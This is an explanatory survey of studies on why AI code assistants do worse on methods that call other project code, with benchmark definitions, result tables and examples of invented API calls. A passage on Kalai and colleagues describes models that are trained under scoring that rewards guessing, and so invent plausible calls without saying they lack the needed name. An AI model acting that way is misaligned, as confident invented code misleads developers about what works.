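# Why code assistants fail on methods that depend on other project code, and what access to that code changes

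## Which methods depend on the rest of a project, and how common are they?

An AI code assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude Code, writes program code for a developer, either by continuing what the developer is typing or by answering a request in plain words. Studies since 2023 have repeatedly found that these assistants do well on code that stands on its own and worse on code that relies on other parts of the same software. This matters in practice because most real code relies on other code in the same project.

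### Methods, files and projects

A *method* is a named block of code that does one job. It takes inputs, called *parameters*, and usually returns a result. (Python programmers say *function*, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The first line, the *signature*, gives the method's name, its parameters and the type of its result, and the *body* below it contains the code that does the job. In Java, every method belongs to a *class*, which groups data with the methods that operate on it, and each class normally has its own file.

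A *project*, or repository, is all the source files of one piece of software, kept together. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, that draws on real software. Its survey of 500 popular Python projects found an average of 238 files and about 46,000 lines per project. A *library* is code that other people have packaged for reuse. The standard library comes with the programming language, and public libraries come from online registries such as PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java.

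An invented example shows how these parts meet. Suppose a shop's billing software has a Java method that works out what a customer owes:

```java
// Invented example. File: Invoice.java
/** Returns the order's total, including tax for its region on its date. */
static BigDecimal totalFor(Order order) {
    BigDecimal rate = TaxRules.rateFor(order.region(), order.date());
    BigDecimal tax = order.subtotal().multiply(rate);
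    return order.subtotal().add(tax);
}

// File: TaxRules.java
static BigDecimal rateFor(Region region, LocalDate date) { ... }
```

The tax rate comes from `TaxRules.rateFor`, which is in another file and takes a region and a date because rates vary by region and change over time. A *dependency* is anything a method uses that is defined outside it. `BigDecimal` (exact decimal numbers) and `LocalDate` are also dependencies, but they come with Java and are common in public Java code. `TaxRules` exists only in this project, and is a *helper*, meaning a dependency that the team wrote for its own software.

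Software accumulates helper code as it ages. *Unsafe and Unused?* (2026) traces "util" files, where developers by convention put miscellaneous shared code, through the history of seven mature open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the web framework Django. These files account for up to 23.3% of all files. In all seven projects, util files have received, on average, at least as many calls as other files for at least the 50 most recent snapshots.

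### How a model writes code, and how researchers check it

A code assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next. The text the model receives is called the *prompt*, and for a coding task it might include a signature, a comment describing the job, and any amount of other code. The model then produces tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time until it reaches a preset stopping sequence or a maximum length (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024, *The Fault in our Stars*). In plain left-to-right mode it uses only the text before the cursor, while in *infilling* it uses the text on both sides.

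A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The average project in the DevEval count has 1.1 million tokens, while GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, took 128,000. Limits have grown since. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 with limits from 64,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to about 1,048,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is still slightly less than that average project. So a person or program has to choose which parts of a project go into the prompt, and those parts are called the *project context*. In *direct generation*, the model gets no project context and works from the description and signature alone.

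*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark that evaluates generated methods by running them. Comparing their text with the developer's own version would penalize correct methods that were written differently. For Java, a script replaces the developer's original method with the generated one in a working copy of the project. It then compiles the changed files, which means translating them into a form the machine can execute. A Java compiler rejects a call to a method that does not exist, and an attempt that fails to compile counts as a failure before any test runs. If the code compiles, the script runs the tests that reach the method, and the attempt succeeds only when all of them pass. Python has no such compiler check, so a bad call usually causes an error only when a test reaches that line.

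*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises results over many tasks with three rates. The *build rate* is the share of all tasks whose code compiles. The *test pass rate* is the average fraction of tests that pass, counting only the tasks that compiled. The *full-pass rate* is the share of all tasks that compile and pass every associated test. These rates can differ widely. In October 2026, the paper reported that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 2,324 functions by direct generation, 54.7% of them built and those passed 89.6% of their tests on average, but the full-pass rate was 40.4%.

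Many earlier studies give the model several tries and report *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is fully correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. With two correct answers out of ten, Pass@1 is 0.2 and Pass@5 is about 0.78. That is a large difference for the same model on the same task, and a Pass@10 figure is not comparable with a full-pass rate from a single try.

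These numbers are only as reliable as the tests behind them. When Yang and colleagues measured the test suites of the 58 open-source projects they gathered, only 27 suites exercised more than 85% of their project's lines, and the Java suites averaged 31.3%. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write additional tests until the overall average reached 93.9%. They also ran each developer's original code through the same procedure to make sure that any failure came from the model's code and not from the set-up.

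### Six levels of dependency

Yu and colleagues classify functions by how far outside the function their dependencies lie. *Generating Java Methods* (Corso, Mariani and colleagues, 2024), which compares four assistants, uses a simpler three-way split. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| CoderEval level | What the method needs | Example | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Only what the language offers without an import | Python's `min()` | Self-contained |
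| Standard library | A library that comes with the language | Java's `Arrays.sort()` | Self-contained |
| Public library | A package from a public registry | Python's `requests` | Self-contained |
| Same class | Another member of its own class | Java's `this.f()` | Class-dependent |
| Same file | Code outside the class but in the same file | A Python function further up the file | Externally dependent |
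| Other files | Code in another file of the project | `TaxRules.rateFor` | Externally dependent |

A function's level is the outermost one it depends on. `totalFor` would stay in the bottom row even if it also called a rounding method inside `Invoice`.

Papers define "self-contained" differently. Corso and colleagues apply it to any method that doesn't depend on the project's own code, even one full of calls to public libraries. Yu and colleagues use it only for the narrowest of six levels, and call a function *standalone* if it falls in the narrowest two. A function that needs only `requests` is therefore self-contained in the first paper and non-standalone in the second. The three-way split also separates its last two categories by class rather than by file. This hardly matters in Java but suits Python poorly, because a Python function need not belong to a class.

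Other languages need different levels. For C and C++, *YABLoCo* (Valeev, Garaev and colleagues, 2025) uses five (none, standard library, file, package, project), and a function's level is again set by the call that reaches furthest outside it.

### How common each kind is

The 2023 count covered the 100 most popular Java projects and the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub. Yu and colleagues first catalogued each language's built-in names, the standard libraries of its successive versions, and the public packages on PyPI and Maven Central. They then listed the definitions in each source file and picked out every type, variable and call inside a function that pointed to something outside it. More than 70% of the functions were not standalone. That group includes functions that only call a public library, so the share that needs the project's own code is smaller.

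DevEval largely removes this objection. Li and colleagues counted functions as standalone even if they used public libraries, and still classed 73% of the more than one million functions in their 500 Python projects as non-standalone. A looser definition of standalone should give a smaller non-standalone share, so the two counts probably agree partly because of which projects were chosen.

The non-standalone functions in those 500 projects had an average of 3.22 dependencies each. About 939,000 of the dependencies were in the same class, 597,000 elsewhere in the same file and 611,000 in other files. Nearly three in ten were in another file, or a little under one per non-standalone function. We can't tell from that average how many functions depend on another file, since some will do so several times and others never. One problem in the benchmark, a method called `namespace` in a Python library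 for talking to mail servers, has all three kinds of dependency. It uses two members of its own class, one class from the same file, and two functions from two other files, one that decodes text and one that parses the server's reply.

The share is higher for Java. Corso and colleagues examined 560 recent, well-tested methods from open-source projects. They found that 53 had no dependency on project code, 101 depended only on their own class, and 406 (72.5%) depended on another class. The assistants they tested did worst on this last group. Just over 90% of the methods therefore needed some project code. That figure is raised by the sample's exclusion of methods shorter than five lines, and by the Java convention of giving each class its own file, which spreads code across classes where a Python programmer might write a few functions together. The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to all code,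 but it seems about right for the documented, tested methods that a Java team adds to an established product.

Larger projects tend to have a smaller share of standalone functions. RealBench covers 61 Python projects that had appeared on GitHub since December 2024, grouped by length. In the 14 projects under 500 lines, 70.6% of functions and methods were standalone. The share was 36.9% for projects of 500 to 1,000 lines, 45.2% for those of 1,000 to 2,000, and 26.2% for the ten projects over 2,000 lines. The decline is uneven, and ten projects is a small sample. Still, those ten average only about 2,400 lines, and their standalone share is already close to the 27% that DevEval reports for projects about twenty times as long. Somebody who uses an assistant for short scripts will mostly be working on standalone functions.

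Functions in large C and C++ projects also call each other often. Valeev and colleagues counted 175,001 functions and 571,883 calls between them in the compiler toolkit LLVM, or about 3.3 calls per function. The ratio is about 3.1 for the security toolkit OpenSSL and the database Redis, and 1.8 for the physics engine Bullet. These figures include calls of every kind, averaged over all functions, so their closeness to DevEval's 3.22 is partly coincidence.

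### What the best-known benchmark leaves out

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021 alongside its code model Codex, has been the usual benchmark for code models. It consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a signature, a description, a reference solution and a few tests. A typical problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, which takes two loops and a subtraction. All 164 problems are standalone, so HumanEval doesn't measure how well a model writes functions that depend on the rest of a project, which make up about three quarters of the code in the counts above.

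It was not an outlier. In the DevEval comparison, six other benchmarks also contain no non-standalone functions at all. Siddiq and colleagues looked at nine benchmarks and found that they sat mostly at the lowest three of the six levels. (They file CoderEval itself under self-contained, which is hard to square with its makers' statement that only about 30% of its problems are standalone.)

CoderEval has 230 Java and 230 Python problems from real projects. It includes only functions with fewer than ten references to outside code, to avoid problems too hard for every model. `totalFor` would easily pass that filter, but a method that coordinates a dozen parts of a billing system would not, so CoderEval scores don't reflect how models do on such methods.

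## How much worse do assistants do on these methods?

In most published comparisons, assistants write methods that depend on other project code correctly about a third as often as methods that don't. It is harder to show that the dependency causes this drop, because methods that call other code may also be longer, more complex or less well described.

### Four assistants on 100 Java methods

In June 2023, Corso and colleagues tested two editor plug-ins, GitHub Copilot and Tabnine, and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. A model might reproduce a public method from its training data, which would hide any trouble with dependencies. The team therefore used only methods that developers had added to GitHub between January 1 and June 10, 2023, reasoning that all four services dated from 2022. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, so this safeguard is weaker for Bard. One of Tabnine's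 correct answers was still identical to the developer's code, and Corso and colleagues suspect that very similar code was in its training data.

They filtered the code of 769 popular Java projects down to the 560 methods counted earlier. To pick 100 of these, they sorted the methods in each dependency group by *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of separate paths execution can take through a method, and drew from across the range. The 100 methods came from 52 projects.

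For the plug-ins, the researchers opened the method's class in the IntelliJ IDEA editor with the method's body deleted and its comment and signature left in place. They pasted the same class into the chatbots and asked for an implementation of the signature. If a class was too long, they cut other methods from the bottom, but never one that the answer needed. They took the first suggestion each time. For `totalFor`, then, every tool would have had the rest of `Invoice` to work from, and the chatbots would have had nothing from `TaxRules`. (What Copilot's plug-in sent to its model from other files is a separate matter.)

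Each answer got one of four verdicts. An *invalid* answer does not compile. An *incorrect* one compiles but fails at least one of the project's tests, and a *plausible* one passes them all. Two of the researchers read all 124 plausible answers and marked as *correct* those that behave like the developer's version, allowing harmless extras such as a check for missing values. They agreed on 105 and settled the other 19 in a meeting. One Copilot answer, for a method that tidies a list of Kubernetes settings, passed every test but crashed when the list was missing, so it counted as plausible but not correct.

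| What the method needs | Assistant | Correct | Plausible (including correct) | Incorrect | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project code | Copilot | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| | Tabnine | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| | ChatGPT | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| | Bard | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Its own class only | Copilot | 14 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| | Tabnine | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| | ChatGPT | 11 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| | Bard | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
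| Another class | Copilot | 8 | 15 | 14 | 23 |
| | Tabnine | 6 | 9 | 18 | 25 |
| | ChatGPT | 6 | 11 | 16 | 25 |
| | Bard | 2 | 6 | 16 | 29 |

Copilot was correct on 10 of 20 self-contained methods (50%), 14 of 28 class-dependent ones (50%) and 8 of 52 externally dependent ones (15%). If it were equally good at self-contained and externally dependent methods, a gap at least that wide would turn up in only about one sample in 250. ChatGPT fell from 30% on self-contained methods to 12% on externally dependent ones, and Bard fell from 25% to 4%. Tabnine was weak on all three groups (10%, 18% and 12%), although Corso and colleagues write that all four tools dropped dramatically.

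Corso and colleagues say they chose 25 self-contained, 30 class-dependent and 45 externally dependent methods, but the counts in their results add up to 20, 28 and 52. Bard's counts for the last group add up to only 51, and the published totals imply that the missing answer was invalid. The percentages here use the group sizes from the results. With 45 externally dependent methods instead of 52, Copilot's rate would be 18%, still far below its rates for the other two groups.

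A benchmark that relied on tests alone would have shown a smaller drop. Across the four tools, the readers accepted 38 of the 47 class-dependent answers that passed their tests, but only 22 of the 41 externally dependent ones. The share of Copilot's answers that passed their tests fell from 70% on self-contained methods to 29% on externally dependent ones, a factor of about 2.4, while the share that the readers also accepted fell by a factor of more than three.

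### CoderEval: only a description and a signature

Yu and colleagues gave their models much less context. The prompt contained the function's description, name and signature, but not the surrounding class or file. Their strongest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time, wrote ten answers per function. The Pass@1 figures below estimate how often a first attempt succeeds. Each group's size follows from the published Pass@10 scores, because with ten answers per function, each score is a whole number of solved functions divided by the group's size.

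| Level | Python functions | Python Pass@1 | Java functions | Java Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 35 | 52.3% | 55 | 61.8% |
| Standard library | 28 | 15.4% | 25 | 71.6% |
| All standalone | 63 | 35.9% | 80 | 64.9% |
| Public library | 21 | 21.4% | 6, counting same file | 0% |
| Same class | 55 | 8.7% | 100 | 22.4% |
| Same file | 68 | 21.0% | (in the 6 above) | 0% |
| Other files | 23 | 9.6% | 44 | 16.1% |
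| All non-standalone | 167 | 15.5% | 150 | 19.7% |

Success fell by more than half in Python and by more than two thirds in Java. Two much smaller models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, scored lower but showed a similar drop. CodeGen's success rate fell from 18.1% to 6.2% in Python and from 26.3% to 7.3% in Java. All three models solved 52 of the 143 standalone functions within ten tries, but only 36 of the 317 others.

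Counting the 21 Python functions that use public libraries as standalone changes little. The rates become about 32% for functions that need no project code and 15% for functions that do. The published Pass@10 of 82.86% for gpt-3.5-turbo on self-contained Python functions must be a misprint, because the other rows fit only 22 of 35, or 62.86%.

### Newer models

*GraphCodeAgent* (2025) reports a similar comparison for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on the 1,825 Python functions of DevEval. Li and colleagues' definition of "standalone" includes functions that use public libraries. With no project code in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 29.3% of the 502 standalone functions and 9.7% of the 1,323 others. Its success rate was three times as high on standalone functions, about the same ratio as for gpt-3.5-turbo in Java two years earlier.

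GPT-4o solved 12.1% of functions that depend only on their own file, 7.9% of those that depend on both their own file and others, and 18.5% of those that depend only on other files. Distance doesn't seem to explain these differences, since GPT-4o did best on the functions that depend only on other files. Without project code, a model can't see the same file any better than a distant one, and functions with both kinds of dependency need at least two things that the prompt leaves out. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The three subgroups cover 1,183 of the 1,323 dependent functions, and the two main groups average about 15.1%, not the 17.2% that the paper gives overall. Errors of that size wouldn't eliminate a threefold gap, but they might account for small differences between subgroups.

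Models from 2025 did little better on the same tasks without project code. In August 2026, *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* reported scores on CoderEval's Python half of 24.4% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 24.0% for DeepSeek-v3.2. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 21.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because their prompt specified the task by signature, while the 2023 prompt also included a description. On DevEval, the same two models scored 12.9% and 13.9%. The paper counts 209 of DevEval's 1,825 functions as failures for every approach, because they failed their tests in the researchers' set-up even with the developer's own code. Leaving them out would raise DeepSeek's score to about 16%.

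These 2026 scores aren't split by dependency, so they show that overall performance is low but not how much it drops on methods that depend on other project code. Both models are open-weight, and commercial ones may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6's full-pass rate of 40.4%, mentioned earlier, is well above these scores, though it was measured on different functions. The newest model with DevEval scores cleanly split by dependency is GPT-4o, from 2024.

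### Is the dependency to blame?

Some of the drop probably comes from the standalone functions being easy. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as simple and practical, such as converting an integer to a string. On Java, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 64.9% of these on the first attempt but only 38.2% of the HumanEval problems, which are more algorithmic. Both sets are standalone, so project dependencies can't explain this 27-point gap. CoderEval's comparison of standalone and dependent functions doesn't control for difficulty.

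Python functions that use only the standard library need nothing from the project, yet gpt-3.5-turbo solved only 15.4% of them, almost the same rate as in the non-standalone group. The whole standalone advantage in Python therefore comes from 35 self-contained functions. In Java, the standard-library functions were the easiest group. With groups this small, such a reversal could easily arise by chance. Each of the 28 Python standard-library functions changes the solve rate by 3.6 percentage points, and the zeros for two Java levels are based on six functions in total.

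The wording of the task also affects scores. Yu and colleagues had 13 engineers write fresh descriptions of every function, and the new wording raised gpt-3.5-turbo's first-attempt score from 21.1% to 26.6% in Python and lowered it from 35.4% to 27.0% in Java. Effects of five to eight points can't account for the 45-point drop in Java, but uneven descriptions could explain a noticeable part of the 20-point drop in Python.

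CoderEval's exclusion of functions with ten or more outside references has the opposite effect. Including them would almost certainly lower the non-standalone score, so the exclusion makes the measured drop too small.

Corso and colleagues sampled from across the range of complexity within each group, but this doesn't make the groups equally complex. The self-contained methods fell into seven levels of complexity. The externally dependent group had nearly eight times as many methods and probably covered more levels, so sampling evenly across them would select more of its complicated methods. Some of Copilot's extra failures may be due to this difference in complexity.

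*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025), a larger study, used statistics to try to separate the effect of dependencies from general difficulty. Seven models, including GPT-5, filled in whole Python classes from a skeleton of signatures and descriptions. They passed 84–89% of tests on 100 classes that researchers had written for a benchmark, and 25–34% on 400 classes from real projects. The study then split the classes in half by coupling, meaning how much they rely on other classes, and estimated the gap within each half. On the statistical model's scale, the gap was 0.86 to 0.90 among classes with little coupling and 0.95 to 1.10 among the dependency-heavy ones. Most of the gap was present even among classes with little coupling, so the drop in scores from a hand-made benchmark to real code doesn't measure the effect of dependencies.

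A program generated the tests behind that result, and they exercised 59% of the branches in the real classes against 93% in the hand-made ones, although adjusting for this barely changed the estimates. More importantly, no model in the experiment saw any project code, and Rahman and colleagues concede that they can't rule out missing context as a reason for the poor results on real classes. Even a class with little coupling may have to follow conventions that appear only elsewhere in the project. *GraphCodeAgent* provides some evidence for this. When GPT-4o also received related project code, its score on DevEval's standalone functions rose from 29.3% to as much as 60.2%.

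Results from 2023 suggest that assistants do worse on dependent methods because they can't see the code those methods use. In the Java study by Corso and colleagues, the tools could see the class each method belonged to, and methods that used only that class were no harder than self-contained ones. Copilot scored 50% on both groups, and ChatGPT scored 39% on the class-dependent methods and 30% on the self-contained ones. In CoderEval, where the class was hidden, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 22.4% on same-class Java functions and 64.9% on standalone ones. The methods, the grading and possibly the version of ChatGPT differed between the two studies, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

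The other is the way the externally dependent methods failed. If they were only more intricate, more of the tools' answers should have compiled but given wrong results. For Copilot, the share that did so was 30% for self-contained methods, 21% for class-dependent ones and 27% for externally dependent ones, and for the other three tools it fell as dependencies spread. The share that didn't compile grew instead, in Copilot's case from none of 20 to 4 of 28 to 23 of 52. Code that doesn't compile can't be tested, so compile errors can hide faulty logic. Of Copilot's answers that did compile, 14 of 29 externally dependent ones failed a test, against 6 of 20 self-contained ones, so the dependent methods may be somewhat harder in other ways as well. But Java's grammar is the same for all three groups, and most of Copilot's 23 compile failures were probably names or types that the compiler couldn't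 match to anything in the project.

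## Why does a model that cannot see the project get the call wrong?

A helper's name is arbitrary. Whoever wrote `TaxRules.rateFor` could have called it `lookupRate` and passed in the whole order. The description of `totalFor` mentions tax, a region and a date, but it fits either choice. So a model can only get the name from project code in its prompt or from its training data, which won't contain it unless the project is public, and perhaps not even then.

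If both sources lack the name, the model still has to put something after `BigDecimal rate =`. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks a likely one, and repeats. Many Java methods start with `get`, and the comment mentions tax, so the model may well write `TaxService.getTaxRate(order.region())`. Each piece of that line follows sensibly from the one before, but the project has no such class or method. Researchers call this an *API hallucination*, where an API (application programming interface) is the set of methods that a class or library offers to other code. A plainer name is *invented call*.

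Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, traced one such error token by token. In a public Java project that simulates artificial characters, a method had to check whether a character would react to something it had observed. The right call was `reaction.willReact()`. Java programmers usually start the name of a yes-or-no method with `is`, and a model that had only the unfinished method in its prompt wrote `reaction.isReacting()`. Once it had written `is`, it could no longer produce `willReact`. The model's score for `is` was −1.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 31% if the score is a natural logarithm, as the other published values suggest. A developer doesn't see that number, so `isReacting()` looks the same in the editor as a call with a probability of 99%.

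Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models make errors of this sort even when their training data contain none. They asked an open model three times for one author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their argument goes through an easier task. A model that wrote only true statements could also sort true statements from false ones, by how probable it makes each. So where sorting is impossible, false statements have to follow. For a *base model*, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, they prove that

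$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid?") is the same model's error rate when it sorts an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, $|E|$ is the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after this stage of training. If a fact follows no pattern and never appears in training, the model can only guess whether a statement about it is valid, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ approaches one half and the bound approaches 1. Facts that appear only once also cause errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

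If `rateFor` belongs to a private project, it appears zero times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss code, so this extends their result by analogy. Method names are also less arbitrary than birthdays because teams follow naming habits, and a model that reproduces those habits will sometimes guess the right name.

Their account may also explain why models seldom stop and ask for the missing name. Later training tunes models to do well on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Code benchmarks work the same way. If a model left `totalFor` unfinished, with a note that it needed the name of the tax helper, CoderEval would give it zero, as it would for a call to `getTaxRate`.

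### What the errors look like

An invented name is only one possible result. A model that has not seen `TaxRules` might plausibly write any of the following lines in `totalFor`.

| Error | In the tax example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | `TaxRules.getTaxRate(order.region())` | Java refuses to compile it |
| Wrong parameters or types | `TaxRules.rateFor(order.region())`, without the date | Java refuses to compile it |
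| Misread return value | Divides the rate by 100, as if 0.2 meant 0.2% | Compiles, and charges a hundredth of the tax |
| Missed project rule | Rounds the tax to whole cents, though this team rounds only when it charges the customer | Compiles, and is a cent off on some orders |
| Rewrite of existing code | Lists the tax rate for each region inside `totalFor` | Compiles, and is right until a rate changes |

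Code that misreads a value or misses a rule still compiles in any language, and a test catches the mistake only if it covers that case. This may partly explain why readers in the Java study by Corso and colleagues rejected nearly half of the externally dependent answers that had passed every test.

Rewriting code the project already has, instead of calling it, is the hardest error to spot because the new code can be correct at first. If the code calculates tax, for example, the project then has two copies of its tax rates, and when the law changes, developers will probably update only one.

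### Not knowing a call and not using it

Chen and colleagues tested four small open models, two versions of CodeLlama and two of DeepSeek-Coder, on 200 code snippets from an internal project at Huawei. The models had to supply a call in each snippet, to a third-party library in half of them and to the project's own code in the other half. On average, they invented 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project calls. The larger models were only slightly better than the smaller ones.

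The pattern held on a larger set that the same team built from 98 public Java projects created between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Six models with 1.3 to 34 billion weights (the numbers that make up the network) were given only the unfinished method. They invented about 70% of the project calls in the method's first half and 67% of those in its second. Larger models weren't reliably better. In the first half, the smallest CodeLlama invented 73.3% of the calls and the largest invented 75.6%.

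These percentages probably include some real methods. Chen and colleagues also published how often each model named the same method as the developer. For every model without project code, that share and the share of "invented" calls add up to between 100% and 103%, so almost every call that didn't name the developer's method counted as invented. The models may have rarely picked a real but wrong method, but they often make that mistake with libraries, so the measure more likely counts any mismatch as invented. The 85.25% is best read as the share of project calls that were wrong in name or parameters.

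The team then varied the prompt for the project calls. Snippets of similar code from the project helped, and randomly chosen project files helped more. Even when the prompt listed validated calls, the models got an average of 44% of the calls wrong. Supplying the missing facts therefore removed roughly half of the errors, and the rest must have some other cause. This led the researchers to build MARIN, which blocks invalid names while the model is writing.

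Four small models from 2023 might be bad at following a prompt. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with some larger models. Private libraries are hard to study in public, so they used two libraries released only in 2024 as stand-ins: ndonnx, which handles arrays, and numba-cuda, which runs Python on graphics processors. They wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda. Each model attempted every task twice, once given only the requirement and once also given the signature and description of every library method the task needed.

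On numba-cuda, DeepSeek-V3 solved 29.95% of the tasks on a first attempt without the descriptions and 39.04% with them. Across four models and both libraries, the descriptions raised scores by 5 to 21 points. On ndonnx they helped Llama 3.1 70B a good deal, but even that model, the best with descriptions, solved only 48.58% of the tasks on a first attempt. The scores without descriptions overstate how well the models used the libraries, because the models solved some tasks by writing plain code that bypassed the library.

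The researchers read the failures and found that the models mostly left out a necessary call or made it incorrectly. In one task, the description of `multiply` stated that at least one input must be an ndonnx array, but a small DeepSeek-Coder model passed in the inputs without converting either, and the code crashed. In another, the model passed only the condition to `where(cond, a, b)`, which returns `a` where the condition is true and `b` elsewhere. A model could easily make either mistake with `rateFor`, even if it could see the signature.

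Even newer models don't always call a method they have read. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested *agents*, which are models that work in a loop with tools for searching and editing files. The agents ran on four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and were given 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries. The task descriptions didn't name the existing library functions that would help, and the researchers checked whether each agent's code called the same functions as a reference solution.

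The best of the eight combinations of model and tools missed 24.3% of the library's functions, partly because the agents never opened some of them. The agents also failed to reuse functions they had written in earlier tasks, but not because they hadn't looked. They reread at least 98.9% of those functions and reused only 67.0% to 86.4%. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained a function that repeated most of the logic of an existing one, up from 13.8% after the first task, while the share of tests passed barely changed. A missed function isn't always a mistake, since the reference solution is only one reasonable way to do the job, but duplicated logic is harder to excuse.

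### How these errors compare with the rest

Invented calls are only some of the mistakes in generated code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, sorted the errors six models made on CoderEval's 230 Python functions. Each model wrote ten answers per function from its description and signature. Two of the researchers drafted categories from the answers to 23 functions. Three experienced Python programmers then labelled the rest and proposed new categories when none fit.

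| Category | Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements (43.53%) | What the code should do | 36.66% | Ignores the requested time zone |
| | How well it should do it | 6.86% | Reads a file with an unsafe loader |
| Public knowledge (31.91%) | Background knowledge | 8.82% | Wrong file layout for a published storage standard |
| | Choice of library | 2.68% | Uses a framework for asynchronous code where it doesn't belong |
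| | Use of a library method | 20.41% | Passes `year` to Python's `timedelta`, which has no such parameter |
| Project context (24.56%) | Code elsewhere in the project | 11.26% | Calls `generate_default_schema()`, which doesn't exist |
| | Files, settings and connections | 12.36% | Adds a non-existent folder to a file path |
| | Software environment | 0.94% | Imports a package missing from the set-up |

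The model PanGu-α invented `generate_default_schema()` when the project's real function was `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. The invented name described roughly the right function but didn't match the real name. Facts outside the code matter about as much as helpers do, since slightly more errors involved files, settings and connections than involved the project's code.

A quarter looks low for a benchmark in which 167 of the 230 functions aren't standalone, but the taxonomy's "hallucination" covers nearly any way that code can be wrong. The percentages are shares of labelled errors, and one answer can have several. The models were also weak: with no project code, ChatGPT solved 10.40% of the tasks on a first attempt, and none of the others exceeded 3.04%. A model that misunderstands the task will make many errors unrelated to missing helpers. If a model lacks a helper and writes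 its own faulty version, someone labelling the errors could easily classify it under task requirements. For stronger models, the share that comes from missing project context is probably higher, though nobody seems to have repeated the count on recent ones.

Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, distinguish names that exist nowhere from methods called on an object that doesn't have them. They asked two open models to replace outdated Android calls in 51 snippets and gave them the name of the new method. Qwen2.5 got 32 of the 51 wrong, 26 of them with something invented, and Codestral got 36 wrong, 21 with something invented. The errors were in the code around the named method. One answer used a constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which Android lacks, and called `setStreamType`, a real method of a different class. Across both models' answers, 27 invented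 items were free-standing names such as constants, and 53 were methods or other members that the object didn't have. Chen and colleagues' example shows a real method called on the wrong object in project code. When the prompt contained related calls from the project, one set-up produced `reaction.getReaction()`, but `getReaction` belongs to another object.

How many errors count as inventions depends on the definition. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, reserve "hallucination" for code that would work if an imagined function or parameter existed. On three Python benchmarks that require libraries, they found such features in 8.1% to 40% of the answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They counted these by the type of error Python raised, but a type error can also come from an ordinary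 mistake, such as adding a number to text, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

### Why popular libraries are easier, and when they aren't

The 12.75% in the Huawei study is low because popular libraries appear many times in any code model's training data. The name `requests.get` is as arbitrary as `rateFor`, but it appears in so many public files that models reproduce it reliably. Models lose that advantage when a library is private, rare, or different from the version in most of the training data.

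Private libraries are the closest case to a project's own helpers. Companies keep these libraries, their documentation and the code that uses them out of public view. The usual remedy is to add documentation to the prompt, but *Learning from Execution* (2026) points out that the model starts afresh with every request, so it never becomes familiar with the library as a new employee would after a few weeks. The ndonnx and numba-cuda results are consistent with this.

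Changes in public libraries cause a different problem, because the model's training data contains several correct answers and only one of them suits the project. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) presents 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. One is to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with a parameter called `bw`, but that version uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Every prompt named the version, and the tests ran with that version installed. The strongest models of early 2025, among them o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved between 48% and 51% of the problems.

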